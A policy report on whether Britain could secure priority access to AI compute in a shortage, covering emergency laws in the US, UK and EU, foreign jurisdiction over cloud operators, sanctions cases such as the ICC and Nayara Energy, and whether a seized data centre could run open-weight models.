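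Some allies have a security-of-supply arrangement with the Pentagon, in which each side agrees to support the other's requests for priority deliveries. Britain has had one for years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added nine countries to its list in 2024, including Japan, Norway, South Korea and Singapore. The Pentagon can put a compulsory rating on an order with an American supplier, but partners without such a law, like Britain, ask their companies to promise voluntarily to prioritise American orders.

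These arrangements cover defence. A request for compute for the NHS would have to go through the critical infrastructure route, in which the foreign government applies to FEMA. Both routes use the same form, and in both an American department must first decide that the request promotes American national defence.

In the worked example, B hosted every server and put its own users first, so A's users got nothing, even with a contract. A rating from B could give A's government priority even though A hosts no servers, because A's order would then be among those the company has to fill first.

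But B would decide whether to grant it. American rules don't oblige the Pentagon or FEMA to agree, and they would be most reluctant in the situation A fears, when American agencies are short of compute. A rating would also cover only a particular order for a programme that Washington had approved. It could plausibly protect a British military system or perhaps a hospital network, but is unlikely to cover every British company that uses a chatbot. The arrangement usefully supplements a contract, but it leaves Britain dependent on another government's goodwill.

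### Britain's emergency regulations

Britain has no equivalent of the rating system. Its broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows ministers to make temporary laws called emergency regulations. Within certain limits, these can do anything an Act of Parliament could, and the Act expressly mentions the requisition of property "with or without compensation". Ministers could therefore use them to compel a private operator, for example by ordering a cloud company in Slough to serve the NHS before its other customers.

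The Act first requires an emergency, which it defines as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Its list of harms to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or the supply of money, food, water or energy, but not disruption to computing. A shortage that only made chatbots slow or expensive would probably not qualify, but one that stopped card payments or closed hospital systems very likely would.

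The need must also be urgent, and ministers must be satisfied that existing laws wouldn't meet it, or wouldn't meet it quickly enough. The regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones if the emergency continues. They can't create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

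These limits suit a flood or a fuel blockade better than a compute shortage, which could last a year or more. Ministers would have to renew the regulations each month and argue each time that the matter was still urgent. They would more likely use the regulations for the first few weeks while asking Parliament for a new statute. Ministers had never used Part 2 before the COVID-19 pandemic, and during it they relied on the Coronavirus Act 2020 instead.

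A second British power is narrower but easier to use. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, brings data centres under cyber security regulation if they are 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a business runs them only for itself. It also lets ministers give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. A company that disobeys could be fined the higher of £17 million and 10% of its worldwide turnover, which for a hyperscaler is many billions of pounds.

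Such a direction probably could not put one customer ahead of another in an ordinary shortage, because the power is meant for threats to the security of computer systems, such as an attack or a compromised component, not for a lack of capacity. If an attack had knocked out half of a company's British servers, a minister might have a case for directing the company to restore service to hospitals first. In the nearest precedent, in 2022, the government used a similar power in telecoms law to make operators remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from their 5G networks, not to decide which customers they served first.

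So Britain could act, but it has no standing procedure for ranking users of compute. American agencies can claim priority through forms, ratings and deadlines that suppliers have known for decades. British ministers would have to work out during the crisis whom to protect, which companies to order and how much capacity to demand. They could avoid much of this work by drafting the regulations in advance, which would cost far less than building a data centre.

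### Chips, goods and services in European law

The European Union has two laws that allow priority orders, but neither would help much in getting compute. The European Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission issue priority-rated orders after the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has declared a semiconductor crisis. The orders can only go to chip factories with a special status under the Act, or to companies that accepted the obligation in return for public money. The Commission could make such a factory put chips for medical equipment first, but it couldn't make a cloud company in Frankfurt give a hospital time on its servers. It also couldn't do much about a shortage of accelerators, since the most advanced ones come mainly from factories in Taiwan.

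The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers a wider range of products but is less strict. In an emergency, the Commission can send a company a priority-rated request for goods needed to deal with the crisis. The company may decline, but if it accepts, it must fill the request before its other orders, and the law protects it from claims by customers who have to wait. Servers might count as goods, but renting time on them is a service, so priority-rated requests don't appear to cover cloud computing.

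The European Commission's April 2025 plans for the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act did not include a power to put European users first when servers are full. The main aim was to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, with faster permits for new sites. The Commission also wanted certain highly critical uses to run on secure cloud capacity based in the EU. These plans would increase the number of servers in Europe and could direct some public contracts to them.

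Member states keep their own emergency powers, and some are much broader than the two EU laws. France revised its Defence Code in 2023. If there is a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the cabinet can now requisition any person or company, and any goods and services needed to meet the threat. Because it covers services, the French law fits compute better than either EU law. A French hospital may therefore have a stronger claim on a French data centre under French law than under EU law.

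### A Dutch order and its consequences

In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Ministers feared that Wingtech would move production and technology out of Europe. The order allowed the economy minister to block or reverse company decisions that might endanger the supply of chips in an emergency. The government had never used the law this way before.

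China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers soon ran short of the parts the Dutch order was supposed to secure. The minister suspended the order in November 2025, after about seven weeks.

The case involved simple chips rather than compute, but it is the best evidence so far of what can happen when a host state gives orders to a foreign-owned technology company. The Dutch government acted quickly, using a law more than seventy years old. The order worked in Nijmegen but not in China, where the company did the next step of the work. A data centre may also depend on other countries for its software, replacement chips and models. A host state has to consider both whether its law covers the building and what the company's home government might do in return.

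### Compensation, treaties and delay

Emergency laws seldom let a government use private property without paying for it. In Britain the Human Rights Act protects possessions, and emergency regulations can't change that Act. The state may interfere with property in the public interest if it strikes a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights. The European Court of Human Rights has held that taking property without paying a sum reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate. So although the Civil Contingencies Act allows requisition without compensation, a company that received nothing would have a good case in court.

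McKinsey expects the British public sector to need 200 MW in 2030. That capacity would cost about $400 million a month, whether ministers requisitioned it or rented it, based on the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a full site with recent Nvidia chips. Requisitioning might let the state pay less than the inflated price of a shortage, but the main benefit would be access to the compute.

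Customers displaced by a government order may get no compensation. In 1918 the American government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year. Omnia Commercial, which had a contract to buy a large amount of that steel at a low price, sued for compensation. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1923 because the government had taken the steel, not Omnia's contract. A British ministry that rents servers in Virginia runs the same kind of risk, because even a valid contract might be worth little if the American government orders the supplier to serve someone else.

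A British order would protect the supplier less than an American one, because Britain has no standing equivalent of section 707. Emergency regulations could excuse the supplier from liability under British law. But if it had displaced a New York bank whose contract was under New York law, an American court might not accept the order as an excuse. The supplier would then have a reason to resist the order or ask ministers to cover its losses.

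Foreign owners may also have rights under investment treaties, which let them take a state to international arbitration. British treaties commonly require compensation for expropriation, and many specifically cover requisition by the authorities. Wingtech has threatened to bring a claim against the Netherlands under the Dutch investment treaty with China. Britain has no investment treaty with the United States, so the largest cloud companies can't bring such a claim against Britain directly, though they might be able to through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with Britain.

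An emergency is an uncertain defence in such cases. Argentina froze gas companies' prices during its economic collapse in 2002, and two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought similar claims. In 2005 the CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded the company $133 million. A year later the LG&E tribunal accepted the plea for the worst 17 months of the crisis.

Arbitration takes years, so it would rarely stop an order during a shortage. It makes the order more expensive afterwards, and the prospect may discourage ministers from giving one. Domestic lawsuits are a more immediate obstacle, because a judge can suspend or strike down emergency regulations within days. Ministers would be safest with a narrow order, such as one requiring a company to supply a named hospital network at a fair price for 30 days.

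## Who operates the data centres and which other governments can command them

Most of the large cloud companies that a British minister might give orders to are American, so they must also obey the US government. If the two governments want different things from the same servers, British law only partly determines the outcome.

### Two legal claims to one server

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may apply its laws, including the territorial principle, which covers what happens on its own soil, and the nationality principle, which covers its citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies both principles to data centres. If Microsoft runs a server in Slough, Britain has a claim to regulate it because the server is on British soil, and the United States has one because Microsoft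 is American.

Cloud companies often work abroad through local subsidiaries. CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company with data centres in Crawley and London Docklands, gave evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee as the UK subsidiary of an American business (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The US government has a weaker legal claim over a British subsidiary than over its American parent, but it can order the parent to instruct the subsidiary.

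Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates, or it has an agreement with the other government.

Research is divided on whether a data centre's host state or its operator's home state has the stronger claim. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that host states are better placed to impose their rules on AI systems, because a state finds it hard to enforce its laws on computers abroad and the other country may object. The same researchers give more weight to the home state in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (2025). They explain that undersea data cables used to converge on a few landing points, which gave power to the countries where the cables came ashore. Since about 2010, the hyperscalers have laid their own cables between data centres in many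 countries. The network is now more spread out but owned by fewer companies, whose home governments are best able to exploit it.

Both arguments can be right, because a host state is better placed to inspect a site or stop something from happening there, while a home state is better placed to change how the whole company behaves. Priority access is closer to changing the company's behaviour, because it means changing whom the company serves.

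### When both governments want the same capacity

Suppose country B is also the home state of the cloud company in the earlier example, which has 100 MW of servers in country A and 900 MW in B. B orders the company to serve B's users first from all its servers, including those in A. A orders it to serve A's users first from the servers in A. B's users want 1,200 MW, so B's order covers all 1,000 MW of the company's servers. The company can't obey both orders, because A's order covers 50 MW of the same servers.

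B gains little if the company obeys it. B's users then get 83% of what they want, compared with 79% if the company gives A its 50 MW. A's users get all they want with the 50 MW and nothing without it. B might therefore drop its demand, especially if A is an ally. If B insists, the outcome depends on what each government can do to the company.

Host country A can prosecute the company's local managers and seize the site, but the executives, the headquarters and nine tenths of the servers are in country B. Users in A account for about 3% of demand for the company's services and users in B for 80%, so B can also threaten the company with a much larger loss of business. If engineers in B decide which jobs run where, the company can obey B by continuing to operate as usual, while A has to find a way to change what the servers do.

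Britain has more influence with Microsoft than A has in the example. Microsoft's Hugh Milward told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in February that Britain was probably the company's second most important market. But the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said to him that the American government had "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else". Milward replied that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not have a business for long. He had also argued that Washington has an interest in exporting American technology. These are good reasons to think that Washington would hesitate to order Microsoft to cut off customers, but not that Microsoft would disobey if it did.

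The host's order can still matter in American courts, which sometimes excuse a company for breaking an American rule if the law of the country where it acted compelled it to. A formal British order could therefore help a company that would rather keep serving British customers, though an informal request from a minister would help it less.

Home and host governments gave companies conflicting orders long before cloud computing. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by forbidding foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for it. France ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the company did. The United States punished the company by cutting off its access to American goods and technology. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid several companies to comply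 with the American ban. Reagan lifted the ban in November.

The British Act is still in force, and ministers could probably use it against an American instruction to neglect British customers. But compute is harder to protect than compressors. The compressors and the people who made them were in France, and a compressor keeps working after the factory ships it. A hospital that rents compute needs the supplier's help every day, so if the supplier's home government fails to interfere at first, it has many later chances to do so.

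### Who runs 775 data centre projects

Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. They recorded the nationality of each operator, meaning a company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Because chip counts are published for few projects, they used reported investment, totalling $360 billion, as a proxy for capacity.

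| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country, excluding China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies are known to run fewer than a fifth of the projects in the table, but these include many of the most expensive. More than half of the projects have no identified operator, which is the biggest gap in the data. Even if every unidentified operator were a domestic company, American companies would have 48% of the value and domestic ones 47%. If the unidentified operators resemble the identified ones, the American share is about 75%.

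Richardson and colleagues put the share of data centre value operated by foreign companies at about 53%. That figure combines all the American and Chinese operators, although most of the value operated by Chinese companies is in China, where they are not foreign. Leaving it out gives about 49%.

The dataset also includes planned projects, some of which will never open. The researchers found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks in 12% of cases. They also warn that public information on China is poor, so the Chinese figures are probably too low. Investment is also an imperfect guide to capacity because construction wages and bulk discounts vary by location.

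The definition of an operator also complicates the question of priority. The study's standard list of American operators includes Equinix, which is mainly a landlord. At an Equinix site, the US government therefore has a claim over Equinix, but not necessarily over the tenants and their servers.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They start with the 54% that is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The estimate is very rough, because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres and the 48% is a share of investment that includes unbuilt sites. They accept that the estimate may be too high because so much Chinese capacity is missing from the data.

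### Cloud regions and British sites

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford, counts the places where any customer can rent AI chips. It uses information from the websites of three American and three Chinese hyperscalers, collected in October 2023. The study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, 101 of them with GPUs. China had 27 of these and the United States 22.

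Britain had six cloud regions, two of which offered GPUs. The best chip they offered was Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the newer H100. The census predates most of the boom in AI data centre construction, and it does not show how many GPUs each region had. Experts told the researchers that some had very few.

Britain is one of only 30 countries with public cloud GPUs on their territory. But foreign companies ran all the British cloud regions in the census, because the census covered no British providers.

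Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, account for this difference by asking where the AI data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. They added three European cloud companies to their sample, bringing it to nine companies with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found 132 cloud regions with AI accelerators in 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had such regions owned by domestic companies, and Nvidia supplied most of the chips everywhere.

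Britain could not have passed the ownership test, because none of the nine companies is British. Civo, a British cloud company, was too small to be included. The researchers acknowledge that local firms outside the census may add meaningful capacity in their home markets.

Hawkins and colleagues also think attracting data centres "can enhance supply security". This claim supports HM Treasury's side of the argument, but a count of cloud regions can't show whether it is true.

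The most recent map of Britain alone is *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), by the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy (CITP), a research centre. It counts 348 live sites at the end of 2025 with about 2.0 GW of capacity, close to the totals that the government and Alexander reached. There are 117 operators, but the top ten groups have about three fifths of the capacity. Another 0.87 GW is under construction, and developers have announced or obtained permission for 10.88 GW more.

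Colocation companies operate 65% of the sites, and only 16 sites are hyperscale. The largest operators include Vantage, VIRTUS, Ark, Equinix and Digital Realty, which are mainly landlords, along with Amazon and the Japanese company NTT. CITP concludes that a small number of global players own or control nearly all of the sector. This is good evidence of who controls the buildings and their power connections, but much weaker evidence of who controls the servers inside, which often belong to tenants.

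The three sets of data cover different layers, but all suggest that a country can host a lot of compute and operate little of it. The World Bank's estimate that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports is consistent with this. Host countries have some choice, however. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries that import more from the United States or China also host more of that power's cloud infrastructure, but countries with a history of conflict with either power are much less likely to host its companies.

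None of the datasets records which customers use the servers, who has reserved them, or whom the operator would serve first in a shortage. Milward told MPs that Microsoft's data centres run work for "customers all around the world" as well as in the UK, but gave no proportions. Before developers get a permit, CITP wants them to publish the share of capacity they have contracted to third parties. That would help, though a minister planning for a shortage would also need to know who the third parties are and how long their contracts last.

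### The CLOUD Act is about data

People who worry about American power over European data centres often cite the CLOUD Act. Under the Act, American authorities with a warrant or another legal order can require a company subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession or control, wherever the company stores it. Congress passed the Act in 2018, during a court case in which Microsoft argued that American prosecutors' warrant did not reach emails it kept in Dublin.

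Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention two laws with similar reach. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can also give American authorities access to data that American companies hold abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law probably gives Chinese authorities comparable access.

The CLOUD Act governs the disclosure of data and has no rules on computing capacity. The American government can't use it to reserve servers, give its own agencies priority or make a company drop a foreign customer. An NHS trust might object to the Act on privacy grounds, but the Act wouldn't affect the trust's chances of getting compute in a shortage.

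It does show that Congress can impose a duty on a company and extend that duty to servers abroad. Congress could do the same with a law on priority, such as the Defense Production Act.

### Sanctions and export controls

Other American laws can stop a service altogether. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people, organisations or countries, and can take effect on the day the government announces them. Export controls restrict the sale of goods and technology, so they mainly affect what a data centre can install next.

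The Oxford census shows that export controls affect old and new chips differently. Chinese cloud companies had bought some A100s before the American controls took effect, and nine cloud regions in China offered them in October 2023. None offered the H100, which the United States had barred from export to China since its launch. The chips already in China kept working, which is an advantage of having them at home. But chips age, and Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had chip information. A host in a dispute with the United States would struggle to replace its equipment.

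The American government has also come close to controlling where its companies put their servers. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Britain was one of 18 favoured partners, but American cloud companies that wanted a general permission to build abroad would still have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. This would have limited how much compute they could place abroad, even in allied countries, though it would not have dictated whom they served. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

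### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The best-known case of sanctions affecting a cloud customer in Europe is that of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement, Microsoft (2025) confirmed the "disconnection" of Khan, the court's sanctioned official, "from Microsoft services", but said that it had been in touch with the ICC since February and had never ceased or suspended its services to the court.

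It is unclear from the statement who disconnected him. Milward told MPs in February 2026 that the court had made the decision, but Microsoft later asked to correct Milward's evidence on the ICC. Whoever did it, an American sanction led to him losing his account at a court in the Netherlands.

The dispute escalated sharply in the autumn of 2026, when Washington prepared sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) described the plan as also a danger to Europe's digital independence. An unconfirmed report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) said Microsoft had stopped working with the court. The United States announced the sanctions in October, and AFP's *US sanctions* (2026) warned they could cripple the court's operations.

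But on 9 October, the day of the announcement, the US Treasury issued a licence with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported these details, citing a Dutch newspaper. If they are right, Washington can cut off a foreign institution's money and travel while choosing to leave its software running, and it can reverse that choice later.

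Buying from a local company did not protect the court either. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC in September because it feared American sanctions, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). A European company with no American parent may still need American customers, suppliers or banks, so Washington can make a customer too risky for it to serve.

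Many governments now want control over data centres as well as local hosting. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes demands for full operational control and, in some cases, majority local ownership. American companies have responded with "sovereign" products. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase a country's control over its computing infrastructure, but often rearrange its dependence on foreign suppliers. Milward said that Microsoft is also willing to defend its government customers in American courts. That promise would help most against an order of doubtful legality and would do little for a ministry whose supplier had received a lawful order.

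### A refinery in India and a sanction from Brussels

Sanctions can also come from a government that is neither the customer's nor the supplier's. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose employees lost access to their official email and company data. Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for replacement services.

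India had not imposed these sanctions and Microsoft is American, so the EU's influence probably came from the company's large business in Europe. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). If so, a company can cut off a customer on its lawyers' advice, without a government order, because it would rather lose the customer than risk a penalty.

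Nayara sued for breach of contract in the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025). The court closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft confirmed the restoration and said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU. It did not say publicly why it had changed course, so the lawsuit may have caused the decision or may only have sped up one that Microsoft was about to make anyway.

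The case is encouraging for a country that relies on its own courts, since Nayara had a contract and access to a local court, and it got its service back within days. But Microsoft could restore Nayara's email without taking capacity from other customers. In a compute shortage, a company that obeyed a local court would have to take servers from another customer, which might also have a contract and the support of its own government.

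## Whether a government could run servers it had taken over

If British ministers lawfully requisitioned an AI data centre in Slough, they would hold a building, a grid connection, a cooling system and thousands of servers. They would have legal power over the servers but might lack the practical ability to use them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) calls this ability operational sovereignty.

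Alderson similarly writes that a data centre "is not a steelworks or power plant". New managers who took over a steelworks would find the furnaces and most of the workers on site, whereas a data centre gets much of its software and expertise from elsewhere, often from another country.

### What the building doesn't contain

| What the service needs | Where it usually is | What happens if the owner withdraws it |
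|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Partly on site, partly in the operator's other data centres | Running jobs may continue, but officials can't start new ones or change who comes first |
| Identity system | Often in the operator's home state | Staff and customers can't log in |
| Encryption keys | With the operator, or with customers who keep their own | Nobody can read the stored data |
| Certificates and licences | With the operator or a software supplier, which renews them | Software stops or loses functions when they expire |
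| Model weights | On the servers while the model runs, with other copies at the developer | The site loses its original model |
| Updates | With the supplier's engineers, mostly abroad | The service keeps running but becomes less secure |
| Networking | With several companies, in many countries | Users may be unable to reach the service |
| Spare parts | Mostly with manufacturers abroad | Capacity shrinks as parts fail |
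| Trained staff | Technicians on site, most software engineers elsewhere | Nobody can repair complicated faults |

Sources disagree about how much of this an ordinary cloud region would lose. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes that all Amazon Web Services (AWS) regions rely on a control plane in the United States, and that some services, including the one that manages logins, exist only there. AWS's *Design approach* describes the regions as isolated from each other, with a few exceptions such as billing and account management.

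The parts AWS had to rebuild when it created a separate cloud for Europe are a better guide to what a government would need. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, has its own billing, accounts, identity system, internet address service, certificate authority, network connections, security centre and staff. A government that seized an ordinary AWS region would probably have to do without several of these.

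A government that took over a data centre couldn't run the servers just by keeping the local workforce. Alderson estimates that a 100 MW site employs only a few dozen people once it is running. They can replace a failed part or fix a pump, but they don't usually write or manage the software that assigns work to the servers.

Some of these losses would take weeks to appear. Azure Local, a Microsoft product, runs the company's cloud software on servers in a customer's own building. According to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*, the standard version must contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server) keep running, but the customer can't create new ones. The product's system for running containers, a common way of packaging software, is more fragile. Microsoft warns that its certificates expire after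 30 days, and that the customer may then have to delete and reinstall the system.

These are the effects of a broken connection when the customer and supplier are on good terms. A supplier that wanted to stop the service could presumably do so faster.

### With the owner's help or without it

These obstacles matter little if the owner obeys an order to serve the NHS first, because the owner's engineers keep their passwords and the model stays on the servers.

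A company may want to help but be unable to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models days after their release, which forced the company to shut them down. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The interruption was temporary, and Anthropic has since released newer versions. But if Anthropic had been running the models on servers in Slough for British customers, the order would still have bound it as an American company, and the British government could not have restored access by taking over the data centre.

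In a hostile seizure, the owner refuses to help and withdraws whatever it can. The government then has to build a new service on the remaining hardware.

### Three objections to seizure

Alderson gives three reasons why a hostile seizure would achieve very little:

1. Captured models age quickly. If Britain had seized a frontier lab's data centre at the start of 2025, it would have got GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7. He notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, now outclass both and can run on a fairly powerful laptop.
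2. The lab would very likely wipe its servers remotely before the state could take them. The models also depend on supporting software that runs elsewhere.
3. A country in such a serious dispute would almost certainly have lost most of its other cloud services too.

He is right that models age quickly, and recent data show roughly how quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares models by their scores on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

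If open-weight developers keep up this pace, a government that captured today's best public model would have a lead of only three or four months over anyone who can download an open-weight model. After that, the government would do better to use a free model itself.

But this also weakens Alderson's case. He argues that a data centre's value comes from the models running on it. That would be true if good models were available only from the labs, but a government can get one about three months behind the best, so working chips are the scarce resource in a compute shortage. Chips also stay useful for years, much longer than a model does. His example from early 2025 supports this, because a government that had seized those servers could have replaced GPT-4o with a better model at no cost.

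Wiping the servers would matter less for the same reason. It would destroy the weights, which the lab most wants to protect, but the government could use an open-weight model instead. A government that wanted only the chips could let the lab remove its weights first. The lab would still object to losing its hardware but would have less reason to sabotage the handover.

A wipe would do more damage at a hyperscaler's site, where the servers may also hold the records of British banks and hospitals, so the company might hesitate to destroy its customers' data. Alderson gives no example of a company wiping a data centre to keep it from a government, so his "highly likely" is a guess, though a reasonable one about a frontier lab.

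His third objection applies to a breakdown in relations with the United States, which a global shortage might not involve. In a breakdown, though, it strengthens the second objection. Engineers rebuilding a service would want email, technical documentation and libraries of public software, many of which run on American clouds, so they would need to have copies in Britain already.

### Loading a different model

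A leading open-weight model is far too large to run on a laptop. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and that the new model is about the same size. At one byte per parameter, a single copy takes up 2.8 terabytes. Each of the GB300 chips that Nscale planned to install at Loughton has just under 300 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold the weights, and perhaps sixteen would leave enough room to process users' requests. At sixteen chips per copy, the site's 23,040 chips could have run 1,440 copies, each serving many people at once. A government could therefore keep an important public service running with a small part of a large site.

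Ministers might not want hospitals to depend on a Chinese model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, so avoiding Chinese models would mean using a model about three months further behind.

The future supply of models is also uncertain. Scale AI's *The Cost of Control* (2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering export curbs on its top models, including open-weight ones. Such curbs could cut off new versions, but a government would keep any copy it had already downloaded. Scale AI sells AI services to governments, so its argument against building everything at home suits its business, but storing a few terabytes of weights is cheap whether or not that argument is right.

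An index score also doesn't show whether a replacement model will work in a particular hospital. Software set up and tested with Claude may behave differently with Kimi. Switching a tool that drafts letters might take days, but a hospital would want to spend much longer testing one that helps with diagnosis.

The hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the model. Engineers from outside the company are more likely to know how to run standard Nvidia servers than a hyperscaler's own designs. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, for example, runs its virtual machines only on Nitro, Amazon's own system of specialised hardware and software. Scale AI points out that many advanced chips also depend on foreign suppliers for driver updates, security patches and licence servers. A server that needs its owner's approval to start may be worthless to anyone else. If most of the seized servers needed such approval,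 Alderson's conclusion would be right even though models are easy to replace.

Britain could test part of this without seizing any servers. The engineers who run public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI could load an open-weight model onto some of the chips there, disconnect those chips from foreign services, and use the model to serve a hospital trust for a month. The trial would show how many engineers the state needs and which foreign services they had overlooked, though not whether a company's servers would start without the company's help.

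### Cloud services that can run alone

Companies already sell cloud products that should keep working without the parent company. Stanford HAI sorts them into three tiers. In the first, the hyperscaler still runs everything, but the customer gets extra controls, such as holding its own encryption keys. In the second, a local partner operates the cloud with the hyperscaler's technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and the French joint venture Bleu uses Microsoft's. In the third, systems run in the customer's building or another secure site, disconnected from the supplier's global cloud.

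A customer that holds the encryption keys can stop a supplier from reading its data, but can't stop the supplier from turning off the servers. The customer needs a local operator or a disconnected system to guard against that. The table compares two versions of Microsoft's product with Amazon's European cloud. Stanford HAI discusses Amazon's cloud alongside the partner-run clouds, although Amazon owns all of it.

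| Product | Who runs it | What should happen if it is cut off | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Local, standard | The customer, using Microsoft's control plane | Existing virtual machines keep running | No new ones after 30 days without contact, and containers may fail |
| Azure Local, disconnected | The customer, using a control plane on site | It keeps running and the customer can start new work | Microsoft's approval, licence renewals and fewer services |
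| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon staff who live in the EU | It keeps running indefinitely | Amazon owns it, and its global teams develop the software |

In *Microsoft introduces disconnected local instances of Azure, MS365 and Foundry*, Gliddon (2026) reported in March that Microsoft's range of disconnected products included locally hosted language models as well as office software. This is close to what a ministry would want in a crisis, but the ministry has to set it up beforehand. During an earlier trial phase, Microsoft asked customers to supply their own approved hardware, hold an existing agreement with the company and show a business need. An application could take ten working days.

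In July, customers still had to explain to Microsoft why they needed the disconnected version of Azure Local, and accept a limited range of services and restrictive licences (Gaynor 2026, *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*). A government could not seize an ordinary Microsoft data centre and switch it to the disconnected version without Microsoft's help.

The disconnected version still needs updates, which Microsoft supplies in a monthly package that customers can install without an internet connection. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, reported that customers who fall more than six months behind lose support. The software may keep running after that, but Microsoft no longer has to help when it breaks, and known security holes stay unpatched.

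An expired licence can be a harder limit. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Ghosh (2024) asked for help on a Microsoft forum because a customer's licence for offline speech-recognition software was about to expire. The software needed a valid licence even though it ran without a connection to Microsoft.

AWS makes the strongest promise, saying that its European cloud can "continue operations indefinitely" if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only staff who live in the EU control the European cloud's daily operations. Slides from an AWS presentation also list access to a copy of the source code. With that copy, European staff could in principle repair the software, but only if enough of them understood code that Amazon's global teams had written.

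InfoQ (2026), a software news site, quoted a sceptic who asked at the launch what would prevent a remote "kill switch". The separate systems and European staff make it harder for someone in Seattle to turn the servers off, but Amazon could still stop sending updates and new chips.

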